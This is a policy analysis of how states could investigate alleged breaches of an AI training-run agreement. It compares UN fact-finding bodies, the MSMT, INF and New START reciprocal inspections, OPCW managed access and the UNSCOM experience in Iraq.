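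The UN General Assembly can create a body that no permanent member of the Security Council can veto. On 21 December 2016 it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, for an International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria. Russia and China had earlier vetoed a proposal to refer those crimes to the International Criminal Court.

The Secretary-General appointed a French judge, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, to lead the mechanism in July 2017. At first it relied on donations. Its lawyers, investigators and analysts could not enter Syria, so they assembled a central archive from UN bodies, governments, Syrian organisations and people who had fled. Prosecutors in more than a dozen countries have asked for its help. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, but this objection was less persuasive because the mechanism could not compel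 anyone to act.

Because the resolution set no end date, the mechanism never faced a renewal vote that opponents could have used to close it. It still had its archive when Assad fled in December 2024, and its head visited Damascus within weeks. But the mechanism prepares files for courts and keeps most of them confidential, so it could not have told governments within a month whether Syria had broken an agreement.

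Investigators do not always need to enter a country to reach a finding more quickly. In September 2017, a separate commission under the UN Human Rights Council blamed the Syrian air force for the Khan Shaykhun attack seven weeks before the JIM did, although Syria had refused to let the commission into the country. Survivors had reached Turkey with traces of sarin in their bodies, but no comparable evidence of a training run would cross a border.

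For AI, an Assembly body might therefore be most useful as an archive. It could preserve chip sales records, rented-server accounts and testimony until a government agreed to cooperate or a new one took power.

### A panel of like-minded governments

After the North Korea panel's mandate expired, 11 governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue its work outside the UN. The United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries set up the team in October 2024, about five and a half months after the expiry. It published its first report on 29 May 2025, ending a gap of nearly 13 months in which no dedicated international monitor had reported on the sanctions.

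The MSMT relies on its members' officials and intelligence, which give it considerable expertise, and neither Russia nor China can edit its reports. In 2025, 38 North raised the concern that some members would be lenient toward China to protect their trade. The MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), gives little sign of this. It places most of North Korea's overseas workers in China and devotes about half its length to China and Russia.

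Before publication, the MSMT told 35 countries what it had found and gave them a chance to respond. It printed replies that contained substantial new information. An AI panel could copy this good practice, because an accused government sometimes knows of an innocent explanation.

Readers still have to trust the members a good deal. Many passages in the 2025 report attribute their information to "an MSMT participating state" without naming it. One such state estimated that Russian ships had carried as many as nine million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The report also cites the Open Source Centre, a research group, which estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The two estimates cover somewhat different ammunition, but the state's is much higher for a shorter period, and outsiders can't check how it was calculated.

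Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea has called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group". North Korea would probably reject any monitor, so other governments' doubts matter more. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to think the MSMT has less authority than a body with a Council mandate. The forecast suggests that the MSMT could admit more members and explain more about how it works.

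The findings have nevertheless had some use. In October 2026 the 11 governments and the European Union cited them in a statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A similar panel on AI would suit governments that had already decided to act together and wanted shared evidence. If the United States and its allies used one to accuse China, neutral countries would have good reason to wait for a second opinion, and China would not let the panel in.

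### Who would appoint an AI panel

In a dispute between two AI powers, the parties themselves would most plausibly create the panel. They would have to agree on the arrangement in the treaty, before either knew whether it would be the accuser or the accused.

Rival great powers have accepted such a panel before. In October 1904, Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British fishing boats, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia agreed on a commission of five admirals. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each appointed one, and those four chose the fifth, an Austro-Hungarian. If they had failed to agree, the Emperor of Austria would have been asked to choose. The commission reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been present, and Russia paid compensation.

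The admirals had an easier task than an AI panel would, because the damaged boats and most of the witnesses were in Britain and nobody had to open a secret facility. But the composition of their panel is worth copying. Each party's nominee can challenge weak reasoning and explain the final report at home, while the three neutral members can outvote the nominees. The nominees should be able to publish a dissent but not delay the report.

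The parties could agree in advance on a list of candidates for the panel's neutral members. The list might have 60 people, with 20 each in large-scale training, digital forensics and data-centre engineering. Once a year, each party could strike up to five names from each group without giving reasons, which would leave at least ten in each. When a dispute arose, the parties would draw one member from each group by lot. They would not need a trusted official to appoint the members, which would help if Washington and Beijing could not agree on one.

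A party could obstruct panels by blocking appointments to the list of experts. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which by the end of 2019 had too few members to hear appeals. Experts on an AI list should therefore stay on it until the parties agree on replacements, and each group should have reserves.

### Experts with company ties

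An ad hoc panel has one advantage over a permanent agency in handling conflicts of interest, because its organizers know which company is under suspicion before they appoint anyone. They can exclude people with ties to that company and its direct competitors, instead of trying to recruit staff who could investigate any developer in the world.

AI engineers can have conflicts of interest even after they change jobs, because many own shares in companies they have left. A panel member with $2 million in a competitor's stock might gain if the panel's report led to a shutdown of the accused company's cluster. A sensible rule would bar panel members from voting on the findings if they had worked for the accused company or a direct competitor in the past two years, or if they still had a financial interest in either.

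The people this rule excluded from the panel could still testify as witnesses. For example, the panel could send the same technical question to an engineer at the accused company and one at a competitor, and ask both to justify their answers. If they agreed despite their opposite interests, the panel could be fairly confident in the answer. If they disagreed, the panel members would have to test the explanations themselves.

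Daley recommends disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals as related safeguards for testing verification methods before any dispute. He thinks more sensitive assessments would need a cleared or jointly trusted panel that kept its methods secret but released its conclusions and their uncertainty. The same rules would suit a panel investigating an accusation. He also warns that such a panel can't give the parties shared assurance unless they trust it, and a lottery or a disclosure form would not change that.

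### What advance agreement would save

The agreement with Syria on the JIM's work in the country came 126 days after the Council's resolution, which gives a rough idea of how much time governments could save.

| Step for the Syria panel | Days | With terms agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the terms of reference | 34 | None |
| Appoint the leaders | 14 | One day, by lot |
| Hire staff and open offices | 50 | A few days, if staff are on call |
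| Agree with the host on working conditions | 28 | None, if the treaty contains them |

An AI panel might therefore be ready to travel within about a week. That is optimistic for experts with other jobs, though retainers would make it more realistic. Daley also favours joint testing before governments' positions become fixed. He cites the scientists who spent two decades developing methods for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but notes that AI would need much shorter cycles.

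Advance agreement would save little time on the analysis. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) began full operations in November 2015 and published its first attributions the following August. It spent some of those nine months devising a method, because its leaders knew of no precedent for identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks. They defined three standards of proof: overwhelming, substantial and sufficient evidence. An AI agreement could settle such standards beforehand, along with a reporting deadline and whether the panel may say who ordered a training run.

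The most valuable term would be a promise to admit the panel, because without one the panel would have to negotiate entry after the dispute had begun. The promise may still help less than it should, as happened with Syria's legal duty to cooperate with the JIM.

A panel can also stop for lack of money, so the parties should pay for at least one full investigation in advance. They should also decide who keeps the evidence afterwards, because an ad hoc panel dissolves and, unlike a permanent agency, has no archive of its own. Its members would then return to their universities and companies having seen another country's training logs.

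## Reciprocal inspections between two rival powers

Two rivals that can't agree on neutral investigators can each send their own inspectors to the other's sites. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at missile sites from 1988, and the United States and Russia continued, with one gap, until 2020. This section draws on their nuclear treaties and on a less successful exchange of visits to biological sites. The United States and China have not inspected each other's data centres, so for them there are only a few loose precedents and some published proposals to draw on.

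### Sixteen hours' notice

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each gave the other a list of the bases, storage sites and factories involved, and could send its own citizens to check the other's sites. The U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* contains the detailed rules.

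Before any inspection, each side proposed a list of up to 200 inspectors. The other side had 20 days to object and 30 days to issue visas valid for at least two years. Inspectors had diplomatic immunities, so the host could not arrest them or read their papers. The host could strike from the list anyone who broke the inspection rules, and the inspecting side then had to remove that person from the country immediately.

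A short-notice inspection followed this timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 16 hours before landing | The inspecting side announces the airport and the names of the team, but not the site |
| 4 to 24 hours after landing | The team leader names the site |
| Within 1 hour of that | The host stops moving missiles and launchers out of the site |
| Within 9 hours of naming the site | The host delivers the team to the site |
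| Within 1 hour of arrival | Briefings end and the inspection begins |
| Up to 24 hours later | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to 8 more hours |
| Up to 4 hours after that | The team completes its report |

Under the INF Treaty, with the minimum notice and no extension, the inspection report was ready at most 78 hours after the first announcement. Inspectors entered the site within ten hours of naming it, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to 108 hours after they land. This comparison makes the INF Treaty look better than it was, because its inspectors could visit only sites on the agreed list. They were also looking for missiles, which, unlike computer logs, nobody could remove unnoticed in a few hours.

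The rules on evidence would be easier to copy. Only the hosts could operate cameras, but they had to take the photographs that inspectors requested. They used instant film, and each side kept a copy. Someone from each side signed every measurement. If the inspectors still had doubts about a building or an object, they put the question, the host's explanation and the photographs in the report, which both sides signed. Both governments would then have the same evidence, even if they disagreed about what it meant.

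### The inspectors who lived at Votkinsk and Magna

Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20. The plant still made a permitted missile with a stage similar to one of the SS-20's, so inspectors needed to check what left the plant. The Soviet team lived at Magna, Utah, beside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing missile.

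The inspectors watched the factory exits but did not go inside. At Votkinsk, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a single gate, where the Americans could measure and weigh it. They could also X-ray missile canisters and look inside eight of them a year. Inspectors needed their hosts' permission for leisure trips, which could take them no more than 50 kilometres from the site.

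The two sides had equal inspection rights but did not get equal information, because the Americans were watching a working missile factory at Votkinsk, while the Soviet inspectors were watching one at Magna that had stopped making the relevant missiles. After INF monitoring ended in 2001, monitoring continued at Votkinsk under a later treaty but not at Magna, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

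Resident inspectors at a large data centre could similarly check the chips going in and out. However, a trained model can be sent out over a network cable, while a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail. The proposed device for fingerprinting all of a data centre's network traffic would therefore be a closer equivalent of the inspection gate at Votkinsk than a team of inspectors weighing shipments.

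### How many inspections, and what they missed

Each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each side also carried out separate inspections to check the initial declarations, watch the destruction of missiles and confirm that bases had closed.

Official sources disagree about how many inspections each side carried out under the INF Treaty. International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reports that Steven Steiner, the American ambassador responsible for the treaty, counted 540 inspections by the United States and 311 by the other side. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), issued five days earlier, gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet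 probably lists the combined total as the American one. The United States needed more inspections because the Soviet side had declared 133 sites and had 1,846 missiles to destroy, compared with 31 sites and 846 missiles on the American side.

All 2,692 missiles were gone within three years, but the inspections mostly confirmed what the two governments had declared. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Moscow said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. Inspectors had not found the missiles because the bases that held them were not on the inspection list.

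The treaty's most serious dispute began after the inspections ended. The ban on missiles was permanent, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years, until May 2001. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States accused Russia of violations from at least 2013, and Russia made accusations in return. The main dispute was over whether a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, could fly more than 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container to foreign officers and journalists. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge the missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August.

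This INF dispute is the nuclear precedent closest to a dispute over a training run. The missile was available for inspection, but the parties disagreed about what it had done or could do. An old-style INF inspection would not have settled that disagreement either. Investigators would have needed flight-test records, just as they would need training logs in an AI case.

### Settling disputes in private

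The INF Treaty created a Special Verification Commission, where diplomats and technical experts from both sides met privately. Either side could call a meeting. The commission met 26 times during the 13 years of inspections, and the parties agreed on 16 amendments to the document that set out inspection procedures.

An early dispute arose in March 1990, when Soviet officials sent several missiles out of the Votkinsk plant without letting American inspectors X-ray the canisters, because the two sides had not agreed how to operate the X-ray machine. The inspectors protested, the governments worked out a procedure, and X-raying began later that month. A public accusation of cheating might have made it harder for the Soviet side to back down.

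The commission was less useful in the dispute over the 9M729 missile. It met in 2016 and 2017, but the two sides still disagreed about the facts. It had no neutral chair, no staff of its own and no power to order a visit, so it could do only what both governments would accept. Private talks seem to work well for settling how to carry out an inspection, but much less well when one side thinks the other is lying.

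### Fewer inspections, broader visits

Two later treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and New START from February 2011 to February 2026.

| | INF Treaty | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year for each side | 20, then 15, then 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Resident inspectors | Yes | Yes | No |
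| Visits to suspect sites | None | Three listed sites on each side | None |
| Private commission | Special Verification Commission | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

START came closest to allowing challenge inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each side listed three sites where the other could check for the secret assembly of mobile missiles. A party could also ask for special access to a place not on any list, but the other side could refuse.

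New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifying number that inspectors could compare with the declarations, much as inspectors under an AI agreement might check the serial numbers of chips. The notice required before inspectors landed rose to 32 hours. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that both sides used all 18 of their inspections in 2011. Together, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections by the time the visits stopped.

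Some American critics thought 18 inspections were too few. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answers that one inspection of a base with deployed weapons covered what took two under START, and quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, as saying there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility". This is right if each of the ten visits to such bases counts double, which gives the equivalent of 28 visits to 35 Russian sites, compared with 28 visits to 70 sites under START. If each visit counts once, the number of inspections per site rose by only 29%. Negotiators on AI could have a similar argument, since a visit to count chips is worth much less than one that also gives inspectors access to the logs.

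### How the inspections stopped

The United States had already lost inspection access once, after START expired in December 2009 and before New START took effect in February 2011. During that gap, Rose Gottemoeller, the American official in charge of verification, wrote that for the first time in over 20 years her country could not inspect Russian nuclear arms (reported in Bronk 2010).

In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They were still discussing how to resume when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, Russia refused to admit inspectors. It cited travel restrictions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, and argued that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

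The dispute could have gone to the treaty's commission, but in November Russia postponed the meeting. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation the next month. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) argues that the announcement only confirmed what Russia was already doing. The United States then withheld some of its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving neither country with a legal right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces.

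Inspectors had therefore worked for only about nine of the treaty's 15 years. The visits ended because of a pandemic and then a war, not because of anything an inspector found. Putin objected in particular to letting Americans inspect bomber bases that Ukraine had attacked with what he claimed was Western help. A crisis over Taiwan or trade could similarly disrupt an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, even if both sides were complying with it.

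### The visits to biological sites

In 1989 a Soviet scientist who had defected to Britain revealed a huge secret biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and that September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visits to check whether it had ended. American and British experts could go to any non-military biological site in Russia, take samples and interview staff. Russian experts would then make comparable visits to American and British sites. Visits to military laboratories would follow once the three governments had agreed on rules.

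Western teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including facilities belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The Russians treated a disused wartime plant in Indiana, which Pfizer had taken over, as evidence of an American weapons programme. American drug companies disliked the experience and became warier of international inspections.

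The three governments never agreed on the rules for military sites. Russia insisted on equal access to Western facilities, possibly including some in other countries, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to the Western teams.

The inquiry had begun because there was good evidence against one of the three countries. Reciprocity turned it into a negotiation about all of them, which gave Russia a respectable reason to delay. The same could easily happen in the test case if B agreed to open its data centre on condition that A opened one of its own, then argued for months about which data centre was comparable. An AI agreement should therefore let each side inspect when it has grounds for suspicion, without first having to be inspected itself.

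### American visitors at Chinese nuclear sites

No treaty has given the United States and China the right to inspect each other, but Americans have visited some very sensitive Chinese sites. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran an exchange programme. According to the American Foreign Service Association, the physicist Yang Fujia arranged for US laboratory and government staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. The Americans shared what they knew about accounting for nuclear material and verifying arms control.

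Information the visitors gathered about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. The exchanges ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. China might reasonably conclude that friendly visits can help a rival's intelligence services, and many Americans would conclude the same about visits from China.

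A more recent precedent comes from export controls. Under a 2004 understanding, American officials can visit Chinese companies to check how they use controlled American goods, and Chinese officials arrange and accompany the visits. Since October 2022, Chinese buyers have risked trade restrictions if their government does not allow a check within 60 days. The arrangement is one-sided, and China accepts it because its companies want the goods. It shows that China will admit American inspectors to commercial sites when refusing would do enough harm to its trade.

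### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

The November 2026 Safe AI Forum paper by Shih and colleagues draws on past cooperation to explore how far the United States and China could work together on verification. It also examines how to turn a broad goal for AI into a concrete, checkable claim. An inspector could check whether "no run at this site exceeded 10^24 FLOP in March", but "we train AI responsibly" is too vague to check. The paper treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary.

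In the test case, oversight might involve A's officials examining the logs and questioning B's engineers. For proof, B's company might use cryptography to show, without disclosing the models, that its runs stayed below the limit. Infrastructure might consist of chips or network equipment that had kept reliable records since before the dispute.

Cryptographic proof is attractive to rivals because it could reduce the need for visits. In the basic technique, as Lawfare describes it, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's parameters or data. One scholar's view is not Chinese policy, but it suggests that Beijing might resist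 this approach less than it would resist American inspectors.

But a proof covers only the computation that someone submits. B could prove that 100 declared runs were small and say nothing about an undeclared 101st. To rule out a hidden run, A would also need a full account of B's chip-hours, which requires inspections and trusted equipment. This is a good reason to combine the three approaches.

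### Daley's joint secretariat

Daley, an AI professor in Canada, designed a different arrangement in August 2026. In his example, the United States and China would each agree to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Large runs would still be legal, and the purpose would be to keep either country from surprising the other.

Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looked wrong, it would request managed access to the site. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what would follow, such as more inspections or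 the loss of access to each other's markets.

The secretariat would have some of the strengths of a treaty agency, such as a permanent staff and an archive, but would have to satisfy only two governments. It would also give them a single set of records to argue about. Its weakness is that the two governments would control it jointly. If the American and Chinese heads disagreed about whether the evidence justified a visit, somebody would need the power to decide, and Daley leaves open who could be trusted to judge ambiguous evidence. The simplest solution would be to let either side order a visit, which the secretariat's staff would carry out.

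Daley points out that finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning, so he wants monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process. He also accepts that the design assumes a shared interest that may not exist. A country that expected a small lead to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival. Either side might also refuse monitoring because, as he argues, better monitoring can reveal more secrets.

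### Speed and trust

Reciprocal inspection has the best record on speed. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could enter a site within about two days of the first notice because the governments had approved the inspectors, visas, flights and equipment long before. A treaty agency could make similar arrangements, but the evidence that rivals will accept such short deadlines comes from bilateral treaties.

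A government is also more likely to believe its own inspectors. It knows their training, can question them afterwards, and can compare their notes with intelligence it would not show to an international agency. This matters when the accuser is a great power, because its government will decide how to respond. A's generals might not believe an agency report that cleared B, but they would probably accept one from A's own engineers.

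The United States and China have more people with experience running very large AI training jobs than any other pair of countries, but most of them work for competitors of the companies they would inspect. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were mainly military personnel and government specialists, who were not going to compete with the missile makers afterwards. To avoid this conflict of interest, the two governments would probably have to train their own inspectors, with company engineers advising from outside the site.

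### Who can walk away, and who finds out

Either side can end a reciprocal arrangement, which leaves no independent inspectors to continue any part of the work. This happened when Russia stopped New START inspections. A state can also expel an international agency, as North Korea did, but the agency keeps its staff, records and access to other member states.

Reciprocity gives each side a reason to keep allowing inspections, because a government that closes its sites to inspectors loses access to its rival's. This incentive helped keep inspections going for most of three decades, through the collapse of the Soviet Union and several bad periods in relations. It fails when one side values information about its rival less than its own secrecy or its freedom to retaliate. A government that had already started a forbidden training run would probably be in that position.

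Other countries learn little from such inspections. INF Treaty inspectors could not disclose what they had seen without permission from their own government. If one power announced that its inspectors had found a violation and the other denied it, other governments would have to decide which of two interested parties to believe. Jointly signed reports like those used under the INF Treaty would help if both powers agreed to publish them, but they would usually have reasons not to.

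Third countries can take part when the inspected sites are on their territory. Seven European states that hosted American or Soviet missiles agreed to admit INF inspectors, and neither side could use more than half of its yearly inspection quota in any one of them. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the Soviet side's inspections among themselves after 1991, and Russian teams carried out most of the START inspections in the United States. An AI agreement could use similar arrangements for data centres abroad that American or Chinese companies own or rent. Daley likewise thinks a working system would need help from the countries that host chips and cloud services.

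### Equal quotas in unequal countries

The INF quota allowed each side 20 inspections a year, but the United States had 133 sites to inspect and the Soviet Union had 31. In the first year, the United States could therefore use its quota to inspect 15% of the sites on the Soviet side, and the Soviet Union could inspect 65% of those on the American side. This imbalance was less of a problem than it looks because the two sides also inspected every declared site at the start, separately from the quota.

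Under an AI agreement, one country might declare 200 large data centres and the other 50. If each country received 20 random visits a year, the chance that inspectors would visit a particular declared site used for a forbidden run would be 10% in the larger country and 40% in the smaller one. Quotas proportional to the number of declared sites would correct this, but they would reward a country for leaving sites off its declaration. The problem is less serious in a dispute, when the accuser already suspects a particular site. The right to visit undeclared sites then matters more than the size of the quota.

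Differences in openness are harder to correct. Chinese analysts can already learn about American data centres from companies' disclosures to investors, local newspapers and planning records. The United States would therefore gain more new information from a visit to a Chinese site than China would from a visit to an American one. China might demand something in exchange, such as fewer restrictions on chip purchases. The American government would need a law obliging private companies to admit Chinese officials, and some companies would probably challenge it in court.

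Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours a much more modest approach than inspections. The two governments would share methods for dealing with narrowly defined technical risks and leave regulatory cooperation to separate talks. The incident alerts described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) would not need inspectors either. Both measures are more realistic than inspections for now, but neither would help anyone check a government's denial that it had broken an agreement.

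*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. The missile treaties developed in a similar way. According to Steiner, START's inspections were largely based on those of the INF Treaty. For AI, each side could begin by opening one or two commercial data centres to the other's inspectors, who would count chips and test the rules on advance notice, equipment and joint reports. These visits would reveal little about hidden training runs, but each country would already have admitted the other's inspectors before a dispute arose.

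## Protecting confidential information during an investigation

A government that lets inspectors into a data centre to show that it has complied also gives them a chance to learn its secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. The evidence on how protections have worked comes from chemical weapons, missiles and the disarmament of Iraq. For AI, there are only proposals and some small-scale tests.

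### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B. B could arm in secret, and A wants to know whether it is. B will keep its promise only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating, so A needs a minimum level of access to B. But the same access may show A where B is weak. If A learns too much, it may gain more by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the agreement, so there is also a maximum level of access. The two states can agree only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

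Suppose A would accept inspections only if they had at least an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden training run. If B could safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance, no agreement would be possible. If better protection of secrets let B safely allow enough access for a 90% chance, both would accept any chance of detection from 80% to 90%. In the model, an agreement is always possible when access reveals nothing except whether B is complying, however tempting it is to cheat.

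The history fits reasonably well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but are too few to show how often the same problem prevented agreement elsewhere. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a treaty because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks.

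The problem may be worse for AI because an inspector could leave with a copy of the trained model itself, whereas an inspector who memorises the layout of a missile base leaves only with information about it.

### What a data centre could give away

| Secret | How investigators might come across it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Saved copies that show the size of a run | Run the model without paying to train it |
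| Training methods | Code, logs and interviews | Train similar models more cheaply |
| Customer data | Stored queries and training data | Spy on the customers or blackmail them |
| Military and intelligence work | Job lists, account names and network connections | Learn what the armed forces use AI for |

Training methods are probably the hardest of these to protect, because an engineer can remember a good idea, and searching her bag would not prevent that.

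Daley also identifies secrets about the country as a whole. A monitor could use chip inventories, network traffic and rates of use to work out how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. B might therefore object to an inspection even if no files left the building.

### Managed access, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access to protect confidential information once a challenge inspection reaches the site. According to the treaty text published by the OPCW, site staff first brief the inspection team and can point out equipment, documents and areas that they consider sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The team then writes a plan of what it wants to see. The host can propose changes, and the two sides negotiate how much access the team gets to each place. The team should start with the least intrusive methods it finds acceptable.

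The host can clear papers from offices and cover equipment. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the results don't reveal the recipe for a commercial product. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

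A host that uses these rights to withhold something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is unrelated to the suspected violation. The host might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It can protect national security but must not use that right to conceal a violation. Inspectors who are still dissatisfied can't force their way in, but they must report how much access they had and how far it allowed them to do their job.

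Random selection works well when the evidence is spread out. If 5 of a site's 20 rooms contain relevant equipment, inspectors who choose 5 rooms at random have an 81% chance of entering at least one of those rooms. If only one room does, the chance is 25%. In the test case, the chips would fill much of the building, but the decisive logs might be on a single server. An AI agreement should therefore allow random selection for counting chips but not for finding records.

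Covers also work less well in a data centre, because the computers they hide hold the evidence. The team would therefore have to rely mostly on B's duty to offer alternatives. For example, one of B's engineers could run an agreed search while the team watched, with customers' names and details of the model removed from the results. The team would still need some way to check that the engineer was searching the real records.

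### Rules for the inspectors

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how inspectors handle the information they obtain. It is as legally binding as the treaty's articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A state can designate information about itself as confidential, and OPCW staff may see it only if their work requires it. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up at that site.

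The inspected state also sees a draft of the final report and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff should remove this information wherever possible, but they make the final decision. Detailed evidence about the suspected violation goes into an appendix that the staff keep.

OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a general ban on disclosure has no end date. If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate, and can discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, waive an inspector's immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. Under similar rules, a company whose best model was leaked could receive no compensation even if the inspector was punished, so an AI agreement would probably need an insurance fund.

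States can also keep out inspectors they distrust. Under Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends every member the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list and needn't give a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. But once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, that state can no longer remove anyone on the team. This is a sensible compromise, because an accused state could otherwise delay an inspection by rejecting one name after another.

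Under an AI agreement, a state could use the right of refusal to exclude engineers who had recently worked for its companies' competitors, which would shrink an already small pool of potential inspectors. The chemical treaty lets the Director-General refer the matter to the Executive Council when refusals leave too few inspectors, but it doesn't say what the Council should do.

The host can check the inspectors' equipment on arrival and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description. It can also have a representative attend staff interviews and object to irrelevant questions. These measures protect trade secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to describe a forbidden training run with an official from her own government in the room.

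The chemical rules also let the accuser send an observer to follow the inspection as it happens. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer may stay in touch with the accuser's embassy throughout. The host decides how much of the site the observer may enter. An AI agreement should probably keep the observer out of rooms with models or code, and let the team tell the observer only about matters that would appear in its report.

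### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

Rules like these offer little protection if an inspector secretly works for someone else. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy records and take samples out of the country.

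UNSCOM relied on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, and this help was valuable. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Israel supplied documents showing that Iraq had bought ten tons of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for culturing bacteria. When inspectors confronted the head of the biological programme with this evidence in 1995, she admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

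The same arrangement made it possible for intelligence services to infiltrate UNSCOM. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that CIA engineers working as UN technicians had installed equipment to spy on Iraqi sites. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reportedly did not know, and he denied that foreign intelligence services had exploited the commission. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

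Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspectors even if he had no weapons to hide. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for protecting him. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but a tour of them would also have revealed how his guards operated. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved places of this kind. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

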